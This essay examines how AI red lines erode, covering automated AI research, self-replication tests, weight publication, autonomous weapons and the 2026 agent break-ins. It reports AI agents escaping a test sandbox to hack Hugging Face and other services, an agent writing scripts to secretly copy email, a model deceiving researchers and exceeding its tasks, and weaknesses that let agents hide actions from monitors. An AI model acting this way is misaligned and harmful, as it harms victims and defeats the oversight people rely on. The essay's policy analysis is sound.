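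The share of code also doesn't measure how closely people check it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent the same time reviewing as before could spend only an eighth as long on each line. Engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it, but Anthropic says human review has still become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Handing over part of the review can therefore improve the code while people do less of the work, and people can make that choice without trying to defeat a red line.

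The next degree is running experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

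The evidence that models can choose research directions well is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

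Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tried to put all this work on one scale, taken from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.

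Every task at level 4 satisfies the ordinary reading of the Beijing rule, because a person asked for the work and approved it. So the share could rise from 26% to 100% without anyone breaking the rule. If the increase since February was steady, it was a little over four percentage points a month, and it is hard to say which month should have caused alarm.

The index is a rough measure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that Anthropic used AI to rate AI's work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and it doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress became self-reinforcing.

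OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. The company means a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Such a system does more than run experiments but does not lead projects.

Supervision has also become largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to Mint. A monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to a person. Researchers provide another human check because they see the results from the agents they direct. But the agents made more than a billion decisions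 that month, more than any staff could have read.

### Has AI made AI research faster?

A company can hand over a lot of work to AI without getting much faster, either because the work was unimportant or because checking it takes as long as doing it. As late as September 2026, the evidence did not show that AI had sustainably doubled the pace of progress. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

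Then, on 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation for which Anthropic had let it see internal data and interview staff. The main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. In Zvi's account, METR compared recent progress with that from March 2024 to October 2025, estimated a speedup of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it.

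The two estimates are closer than they look. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, which fits the September estimate. Whether Anthropic has passed a limit set at "doubling" then depends on whether the limit counts all the acceleration or only the part due to AI. Because the range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above 2, people could argue either way.

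METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

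Outsiders can't settle the question, because most of the best evidence is secret. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of data that METR itself found hard to interpret.

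### Twenty-five researchers and the trade-off between clarity and danger

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Twenty researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency.

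The sample is small and probably leans toward people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, ten of whom they had found through personal contacts and recommendations. The disagreement about red lines is still informative, because so many of the people who disagreed thought the danger was serious.

One participant, a forecaster at a nonprofit, described a trade-off that affects every limit in this area. "The more concrete your red line," the forecaster said, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. A limit on the share of code that AI writes is concrete, but Anthropic passed 80% without losing control of its research. A limit could instead target the danger itself, which is AI progress that has escaped human control, but nobody knows how to measure that before it happens.

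| Possible limit | How to check it | How it could miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Count lines | People may still make every important decision |
| AI leads most research tasks | Rate records of the work | The few tasks left to people may be what holds progress back, or may not matter |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Compare results with an earlier trend | Other causes may explain the change, and the evidence arrives late |
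| AI can build its successor unaided | Let it try | The test may produce the thing that the limit forbids |

The study's definitions show how much wording matters. Field and colleagues asked about systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. By that standard, AI had probably crossed the line by mid-2026. They took their term from a stricter definition, which requires AI to be able to replace any remote researcher at a leading company, and nobody claims that it can. Their interview script has the full Beijing rule, but their introduction omits the words "and assistance", which makes the rule much weaker because a signature would satisfy it.

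Participants had other objections. One who worked at a leading AI company thought verification would be "a nightmare". Another company researcher said developers might reach a threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case they would have harmed themselves by banning further progress. A third, who had left such a company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Schelling's reason for preferring simple limits.

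Transparency avoids the problem of choosing a number, and it would help with the secrecy around the November findings. But reporting doesn't commit a government to act. If a company reports every quarter that AI leads a few percent more of its research, a government that never decided what it would do at any particular level has no set point at which to intervene, like the parents who watch their child wade a little deeper.

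### From no internet access to access with safeguards

A limit on internet access should have been much easier to defend, since a system either has a connection or it doesn't. Long before chatbots, people who worried about powerful AI suggested keeping it in a "box", where it could answer questions but could not otherwise affect the world. Similar proposals continued into the 2020s, when people argued that developers should not let AI agents browse the web, run code or use accounts, or at least not without a person watching closely.

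In March 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing tool that could read web pages but could not fill in forms. Reading hardly counted as acting, just as a child who dips only their bare feet in the water hardly counts as being in it. In January 2025 the company released an agent that clicked and typed on websites but handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. By 2026 programming agents were running commands for hours, and some had a setting that turned off requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, found that Claude Code was working by itself for longer.

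Each of these products came with safeguards, such as confirmation prompts, restricted permissions and monitoring. The debate shifted from whether an agent should be online to how much it should be able to do there. "No access" was a limit like "no gas" in war, and once developers allowed some access, there was no obvious place to stop.

Giving up this limit may have been right. Agents that can look things up and test code are far more useful than ones that can't, and for several years the harm was modest. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners and over a million credentials. This was bad for the owners, but websites with poor security were leaking passwords long before agents existed. Still, a few years of modest harm are weak evidence about the danger the early proposals were meant to prevent, which was a capable system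 acting against people's wishes across many computers.

### Have companies already crossed every line?

By early 2026, some people who follow AI safety closely argued that developers had passed nearly every red line anyone had proposed. Their claims varied a lot in quality. They were right that agents had gone online, but this was never a red line in the strict sense, because no government or company had promised to respond if it happened.

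They also held that AI had long since given beginners real help with chemical weapons, though no public measurement showed this. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, described earlier, found no clear benefit to beginners, but it covered biology and used models from 2025, so it doesn't settle the question for chemistry.

For self-replication, they relied partly on Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. Those tests covered research, so passing them did not show that the model could copy itself.

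They were more convincing when they described what usually happens. A system gains an ability, its developer releases it, and then people argue about whether the red line covers that ability. They also concluded that drawing more lines does harm, because each one that developers ignore makes the next less credible. The usual reply is that an ignored line at least shows the public that nobody is in charge. The worry about credibility applies best to a government or company that has promised to act and doesn't. The researchers in Beijing had made no such promise, so they had little credibility to lose, and the same is true of most people who publish lists of red lines.

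### When the last person leaves

If people's role in AI research shrinks gradually, the end of that role could still be an abrupt change that everyone notices, or it could be one more small step, taken when almost none of the role is left. Which of these happens depends partly on what is slowing the research down at that point.

A hypothetical project needs 100 days of human work, and AI does its share instantly. The project may also need five days of computation that nobody can speed up.

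| Share of the human work that AI takes over | Length without a wait for computation | Length with five days of computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 105 days |
| 50% | 50 days | 55 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 15 days |
| 99% | 1 day | 6 days |
| 100% | Almost none | 5 days |

If people are the only thing slowing the project down, removing the last 1% of their work cuts its length from a day to almost nothing, and one project could follow another as fast as the machines allow. If computation takes five days regardless, removing that work shortens the project only from six days to five, and an observer might see nothing unusual. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic expects that if AI could build its own successors, the availability of computing power would largely determine the pace.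 In that case, progress may not suddenly speed up when the last person leaves, although people could still lose control of where the research was going.

One interviewee, a professor, thought people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". Another, a researcher at an AI company, thought the process would be much more gradual than the usual picture, in which nothing happens until one day somebody gets it working.

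A company could also keep a person in the process by paying someone to approve each new model with a click. Outside observers would then never see a system improve itself without human approval. The absence of people is a difference in kind, so a ban on it looks like the sort of limit Schelling recommended. But a developer can comply indefinitely while the approval becomes meaningless. To prevent this, a rule would have to specify what the person must understand or be able to refuse, which brings back the questions of degree.

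### Why a visible limit still failed

A limit on internet access does well on the first three of the four questions for any limit. Going online for the first time is a change in kind, anyone can see whether a public product has access, and a company and its critics would agree on whether it does. The limit still failed because nobody had promised to do anything when a developer crossed it, and customers wanted the products.

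Limits on AI research have more weaknesses. The work happens inside companies, and any change in kind comes only at the end. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use, which would leave outsiders with even less evidence. METR got a much closer look than anyone else, but only because Anthropic invited it.

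The Beijing statement did not specify who would enforce its rule, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. McCandlish has promised new safety and security measures and a report on where the company stands in relation to its own policy. If the report concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, the company will also decide how strong those measures need to be.

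## Yes-or-no limits on AI and how they have fared

Schelling's main example of a difference in kind was the difference between nuclear weapons and all others, and the plainest yes-or-no limit on AI also concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. A machine either can order a launch or can't, so it seems this limit can't be eroded in small steps.

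But the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the American government had promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could detect the missiles, judge whether the attack was real, rank the possible responses and recommend one, and the president's approval would still count as a human decision.

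The value of that yes depends on what else the president knows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the warning system raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. About 99% of alarms are then false, and a president who sees only the alarm can't tell whether it is real, though someone with separate evidence might. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed only five, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. If a computer had merged the satellite data with everything else into one figure, he might have had no reason to doubt it.

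A government could get to that point through a series of sensible improvements that each made warnings faster or more accurate. Some might lower the risk of war. A human would still make the decision throughout, but would rely less and less on their own judgment to make it.

No government is known to have let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That may be weak evidence that the limit is strong, since leaders have their own reasons to keep this power. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests may have lasted for a similar reason. Biden and Xi also set up no inspections and did not specify a response to violations, and outsiders would find it very hard to learn what a president sees on screen.

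### Autonomous weapons and the word "meaningful"

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. It relies on sensors and a stored description of what to attack, so the operator may not know what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

Campaigners have tried to draw the line at "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. "Meaningful" is as open to interpretation as the adverbs in the Beijing statement. A person might choose every target, approve targets from a list, have a few seconds to veto each attack, or switch the weapon on and leave. The time available for each approval can also vary. An operator who approves ten strikes in an eight-hour shift can spend 48 minutes on each, while one who approves 1,000 has about 29 seconds for each.

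Autonomous weapons are also already in use. A landmine arguably fits the definition, and since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. Few people object to these guns. A ban on every autonomous weapon, the equivalent of "no gas", would therefore cover equipment that navies have relied on for decades, and any narrower rule has to separate acceptable autonomy from the rest.

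The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. A ban on targeting people is closer to a natural dividing line than a requirement for "meaningful" human control, but people could still argue over whether it covers a weapon that attacks trucks and kills the drivers. Compliance would also be hard to check because, according to Anews, public information often doesn't show how involved a person was in a particular attack.

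Countries took up these questions in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

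On 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of work. A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as translated in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

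The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. Activists say armies have already used drones that choose their own targets, though not widely. Two more years may therefore matter a great deal, because a ban gets harder to agree on as more armies come to depend on the weapons, even if none of them is trying to defeat a treaty.

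### How self-replication turned into a score

In December 2024, nine months after the scientists in Beijing drew their red line against unaided self-replication, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in a paper's title that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They tested two models with published weights. Meta's model made a separate working copy of itself in half of its trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%.

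Whether this crossed the line depends on what counts as help. The researchers asked the models to copy themselves, gave them software for running commands, and put them on a computer that already held their weights. A short script could copy the files and start the program without any AI. A model outside the test would also have to get hold of its own weights, find a computer to run on, pay for it, and avoid being shut down. But the Beijing rule is about what a system is able to do, and the models did work out the steps without further guidance. Getting the weights is also no obstacle when they are published, because anyone can download them.

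The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoided this argument by testing the parts of the problem separately. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, cover obtaining money and computing power, extracting weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. AISI later reported that success rates on such tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

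This showed which parts models could do and which were still hard for them, such as passing a cloud company's identity checks. But it also turned a yes-or-no limit into a percentage, and nobody had said which percentage would be too high.

An average score across the stages of replication can also mislead. If replication takes four stages and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, independently, it completes all four only 13% of the time. At 90% for each stage, it completes them 66% of the time. The whole ability could therefore arrive faster than one would expect from the scores for each stage. Real stages are not independent, however, and a model that fails may be able to try again. A responder that waited until a model had replicated would have a clear event to respond to, but by then copies might be running on computers the responder couldn't find.

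### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing the weights of a single model is about as close to a yes-or-no event as anything in AI. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without restrictions, which only the developer could do before. The developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. Everyone can also see that the weights have been published.

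Developers have still found intermediate steps. OpenAI feared misuse of the largest version of its language model GPT-2, so it published the model in four sizes between February and November 2019. Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it online within two weeks. A company can also publish a smaller model, or wait until a model is a year old before publishing it. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, so it isn't just a way around the limit. But each of these steps makes the next publication look more ordinary.

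The larger problem arises over a series of models. People who assess a new open model usually ask how much risk it adds to what is already available, which they call its marginal risk. This is a reasonable question, and the responder with twenty small steps asked the same one. But if each published model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the marginal risk is always small, even as the total danger grows. So even when the limit is clear for each model, it is unclear for the ability that the models share.

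The United States has never treated publishing model weights as a red line either. In July 2024 an agency of the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights, so a company that needed permission to send a model to a particular country could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights worldwide.

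### Agents that broke into real systems

Breaking into other people's computers has been a crime under American law since the 1980s, long before anyone worried about AI agents doing it, and in 2026 AI agents did it repeatedly.

The best-known case began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In July the agents escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which suspects they were looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

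Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on the 19th, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An advantage of a limit on entering other people's systems is that somebody outside the company may notice a breach and has no reason to keep quiet for the company's sake.

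Even this event built up gradually. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

Reports of similar incidents at other companies soon followed. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Some of these breaches dated back to April. A few days later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorised actions by both companies' models. Meta and Google also had incidents. California, which later sued OpenAI, alleges that the company's models also accessed non-public data from Australian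 government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

It is not always clear what counts as an unauthorised entry. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Counts of incidents therefore vary enormously, and none of the following figures is a count of successful attacks. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public.

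### What the companies stopped, and for how long

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then paused some training of models meant for release for two weeks | In stages. Its largest planned training run began on 28 August |
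| July | Anthropic disclosed three breaches | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments, as it reported on 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 1 October, without internet access |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in internal tests | OpenAI cancelled its release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

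The September incident was an early test of rules that OpenAI had announced in an August post. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If so, OpenAI responded more slowly than it had said it should.

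After the July attack, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. It later had teams of AI agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI resumed training with no internet access.

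The move from "some" to "none" resembles the kind Schelling described, but OpenAI made it for a technical reason unrelated to what a rival expected. The move also restored, for models in training, a limit that developers had dropped for their products years earlier. OpenAI intends to keep the limit only until it considers its safeguards adequate, so it will decide when to allow some access again.

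The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the new arrangement on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

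OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to say when a halt has ended. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the fault as one of degree, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. The cancellation delayed a product by some weeks. The new model may well be safer, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it differs from the cancelled one.

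### Five limits compared

| Limit | Does something change in kind? | Can outsiders see the crossing? | Would opposed observers agree? | Has a named party promised a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on nuclear use | Yes for the order, no for the advice behind it | Hardly ever | Probably not, since each side could say that a person decided | No |
| Human control of weapons | No, except perhaps for a ban on targeting people | Seldom | Seldom | No |
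| No self-replication | Yes for the complete act, no for its parts | In published tests, but perhaps not in the wild | They haven't so far | No government has |
| No publication of weights | Yes for each model | At once | Yes | No |
| No unauthorised entry | Mostly | Often, but sometimes months later | Usually about the entry, less about the blame | Prosecutors and courts can act under general laws, but nobody promised a response to AI break-ins in particular |

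Of the five limits, the one on publishing weights has the best answers to the first three questions, but developers publish weights all the time. The answers are less clear-cut for unauthorised entry, although it is the only limit that has led to much work being stopped when someone crossed it.

### Did the break-ins matter because they were events?

Companies stopped training after the break-ins. By contrast, when Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to rule out an ability, Anthropic held a survey and wrote a report, and when a model passes 10^25 operations, its developer notifies the European Commission. People may respond to events and ignore scores, but the break-ins were also unusually public, had victims outside the companies, and exposed the companies to lawsuits, which could explain the stronger response. The August pause also had a second cause, since OpenAI attributed its slowdown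 to both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

If entering a system without permission were enough to cause a pause, most known cases should have led to one. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control but is known to have paused training only twice. Anthropic's breaches began in April, but its pause came only after the Hugging Face attack made headlines. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Anthropic may not have known about the breaches earlier and many of OpenAI's 80 cases may have been trivial. Still, it fits the view that publicity was a major cause of the pauses. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies have often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

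In the incident of 20 September, by contrast, OpenAI didn't need a badly injured victim in order to act. It stopped training its most capable models even though the agent had apparently done nothing worse outside the company than consult a chatbot. Publicity may have been a factor here too, since four days earlier OpenAI had published a framework that committed it to disclosing such cases even when it was unsure how much they mattered.

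GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception to the idea that only incidents draw strong responses. OpenAI cancelled this valuable product because of internal test results, with no reports that it had broken into anything. But the cancellation came about a week after the September escape, when OpenAI's tolerance for disobedient models was presumably low.

The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that a break-in makes it harder for a company to do nothing but doesn't determine how much the company does. A break-in leaves traces and often a witness, so a company has trouble arguing that it falls within a margin of error, as it could with a time horizon of 11 hours or 71. The two OpenAI pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and OpenAI did not stop all progress during them. If it had, and if time horizons double every four months, the delay would have been about a fifth of a doubling.

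The most far-reaching response may come from outside the industry. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which legislators did not write with AI agents in mind. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

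California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations, the two together would owe $400,000, a negligible sum for a company seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. (A court could count differently, for example by treating each misled customer as a separate violation.) The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over, and it wants an order requiring safe development and testing. No court has ruled on any of this. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would face a limit it could not change on its own.

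## Ways to make a limit harder to erode

AI developers can usually rewrite the limits on their AI. A court order against OpenAI would remedy that weakness, but it would not help a responder notice that many small steps have added up, or persuade anyone to act sooner. Those problems need other remedies, all of which have drawbacks.

### Counting from a fixed date

Suppose a regulator reviews any model that is over 10% more capable than the one before it. If every release gains 8%, the regulator never reviews anything.

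| Release | Gain on the previous release | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 8% |
| Second | 8% | 17% |
| Third | 8% | 26% |
| Fourth | 8% | 36% |
| Ninth | 8% | 100% |

If the rule instead compared every model with the best one on the day the rule took effect, the second release would trigger a review. A developer can stay under the first version of the rule without meaning to evade it. If its models' time horizons double every four months, updating them every two weeks keeps each gain to about 8%.

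A fixed baseline also makes the change easier to measure. If each test result is typically off by 6%, a comparison of two results is typically off by about 8.5%. That error is larger than the gain from one release to the next, so a developer could plausibly dismiss any single gain as noise, but a 36% gain over the baseline would be hard to dismiss that way.

To compare models this way, evaluators have to keep the old model and the old tests. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks, so a comparison across two sets of tasks could create or hide a gain much larger than 10%. Running the old model on the new tests would help until the tests became so hard that it failed them all. Evaluators would then have to compare the old and new models through models in between, and each comparison would add some error.

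The main objection to a fixed baseline is that people may choose it too early. In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, and a ban on anything much more capable would have blocked every useful chatbot since. Even if a regulator reviewed the baseline every two years, time horizons that double every four months would grow 64-fold between reviews, so a ban triggered by a 10% gain would be far too strict. A fixed baseline works better with a mild response, such as re-examining everything that has changed since the baseline was set.

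### How early a warning has to come

A regulator that waits for proof that a model has passed a red line will probably act late. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an earlier threshold, a "yellow line", to warn that a system is approaching the red lines in the Beijing statement. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter assurance and safety measures.

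The gap between the two lines should depend on how wrong the measurements might be and how fast models improve while the responder prepares. If a model's true ability could be e times the estimate, ability doubles every d months, and a response takes r months to arrange, then:

warning level = red line / (e × 2^(r/d))

For a red line at a time horizon of 16 hours, with a doubling every four months, the formula gives these warning levels:

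| True value could be | Time needed to respond | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times the estimate | 6 months | 1.6 hours |
| 3.5 times the estimate | 3 months | 2.7 hours |
| 1.5 times the estimate | 6 months | 3.8 hours |
| 1.5 times the estimate | 3 months | 6.3 hours |

The first two rows assume roughly the same uncertainty as METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A warning level of 1.6 hours would have been useful, though it seems extremely cautious. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. Seven months later, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not say whether the model was above or below 16 hours.

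An alarm set at a tenth of the limit would also subject many harmless models to extra tests, and people might start to ignore it. More precise tests or a faster response would allow the alarm to be set closer to the limit.

A warning level can also erode. The objection that ignored limits weaken later ones applies especially to warning levels, because developers will reach them first and more often. It would help to attach a small response that the responder is willing to carry out every time, and to use the months before the main limit is reached to agree on measurements and prepare the larger response.

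Yang and colleagues also plotted capability against safety on a graph, where the two should ideally rise together along a 45° line. The red lines are in the region where capability is far ahead of safety, so a developer could move out of it by improving its safeguards. OpenAI treated Astra in much this way. But capability and safety have no common unit, so rescaling either axis changes the angle of the line.

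### A response that happens by default

A responder that must decide again at every step can always find a reason to wait. A law could instead impose restrictions once a model reaches the warning level, unless its developer shows that the model is still below the red line.

The 2015 agreement with Iran had a default of this kind. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto this, and the sanctions returned in September 2025 over their objections.

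Some experts want something similar for AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed red lines. One idea with notable support was to impose automatic restrictions, which could slow or stop development, when AI reaches certain capability milestones. The participants did not define the milestones. They also discussed requiring proof that AI products aimed at children are safe before they are sold, as with medicines.

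An automatic response needs a precise trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. Test scores are more exact, but they show what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The paper describes a method that estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a set level of risk. A high enough probability could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

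The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to guess many of them. Even if the method stopped a developer from arguing about the wording of a limit, the developer could still argue about these guesses.

Governments can also switch off an automatic response. American law had already cut off aid to Pakistan when Congress waived the restriction for five years. Participants in the London meeting expected governments and companies to claim similar exemptions for AI on national security grounds, by arguing that superficial human oversight was enough. A waiver would be harder to abuse if it lasted only a few months and each renewal needed a public vote.

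Automatic restrictions will sometimes hold back a harmless model, which is another reason to start with mild ones. For example, a developer might have to answer the regulator's questions before offering a new model to more than a few thousand users. Legislators would be more likely to leave that rule in force than one that shut down a popular product.

The London participants also suggested using cryptography to stop developers from quietly changing their commitments. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its thresholds and test plans before it sees any results. If it later changed a single word, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would prevent secret changes, but Anthropic and OpenAI made their most important changes openly.

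### Twenty steps at a 5% risk

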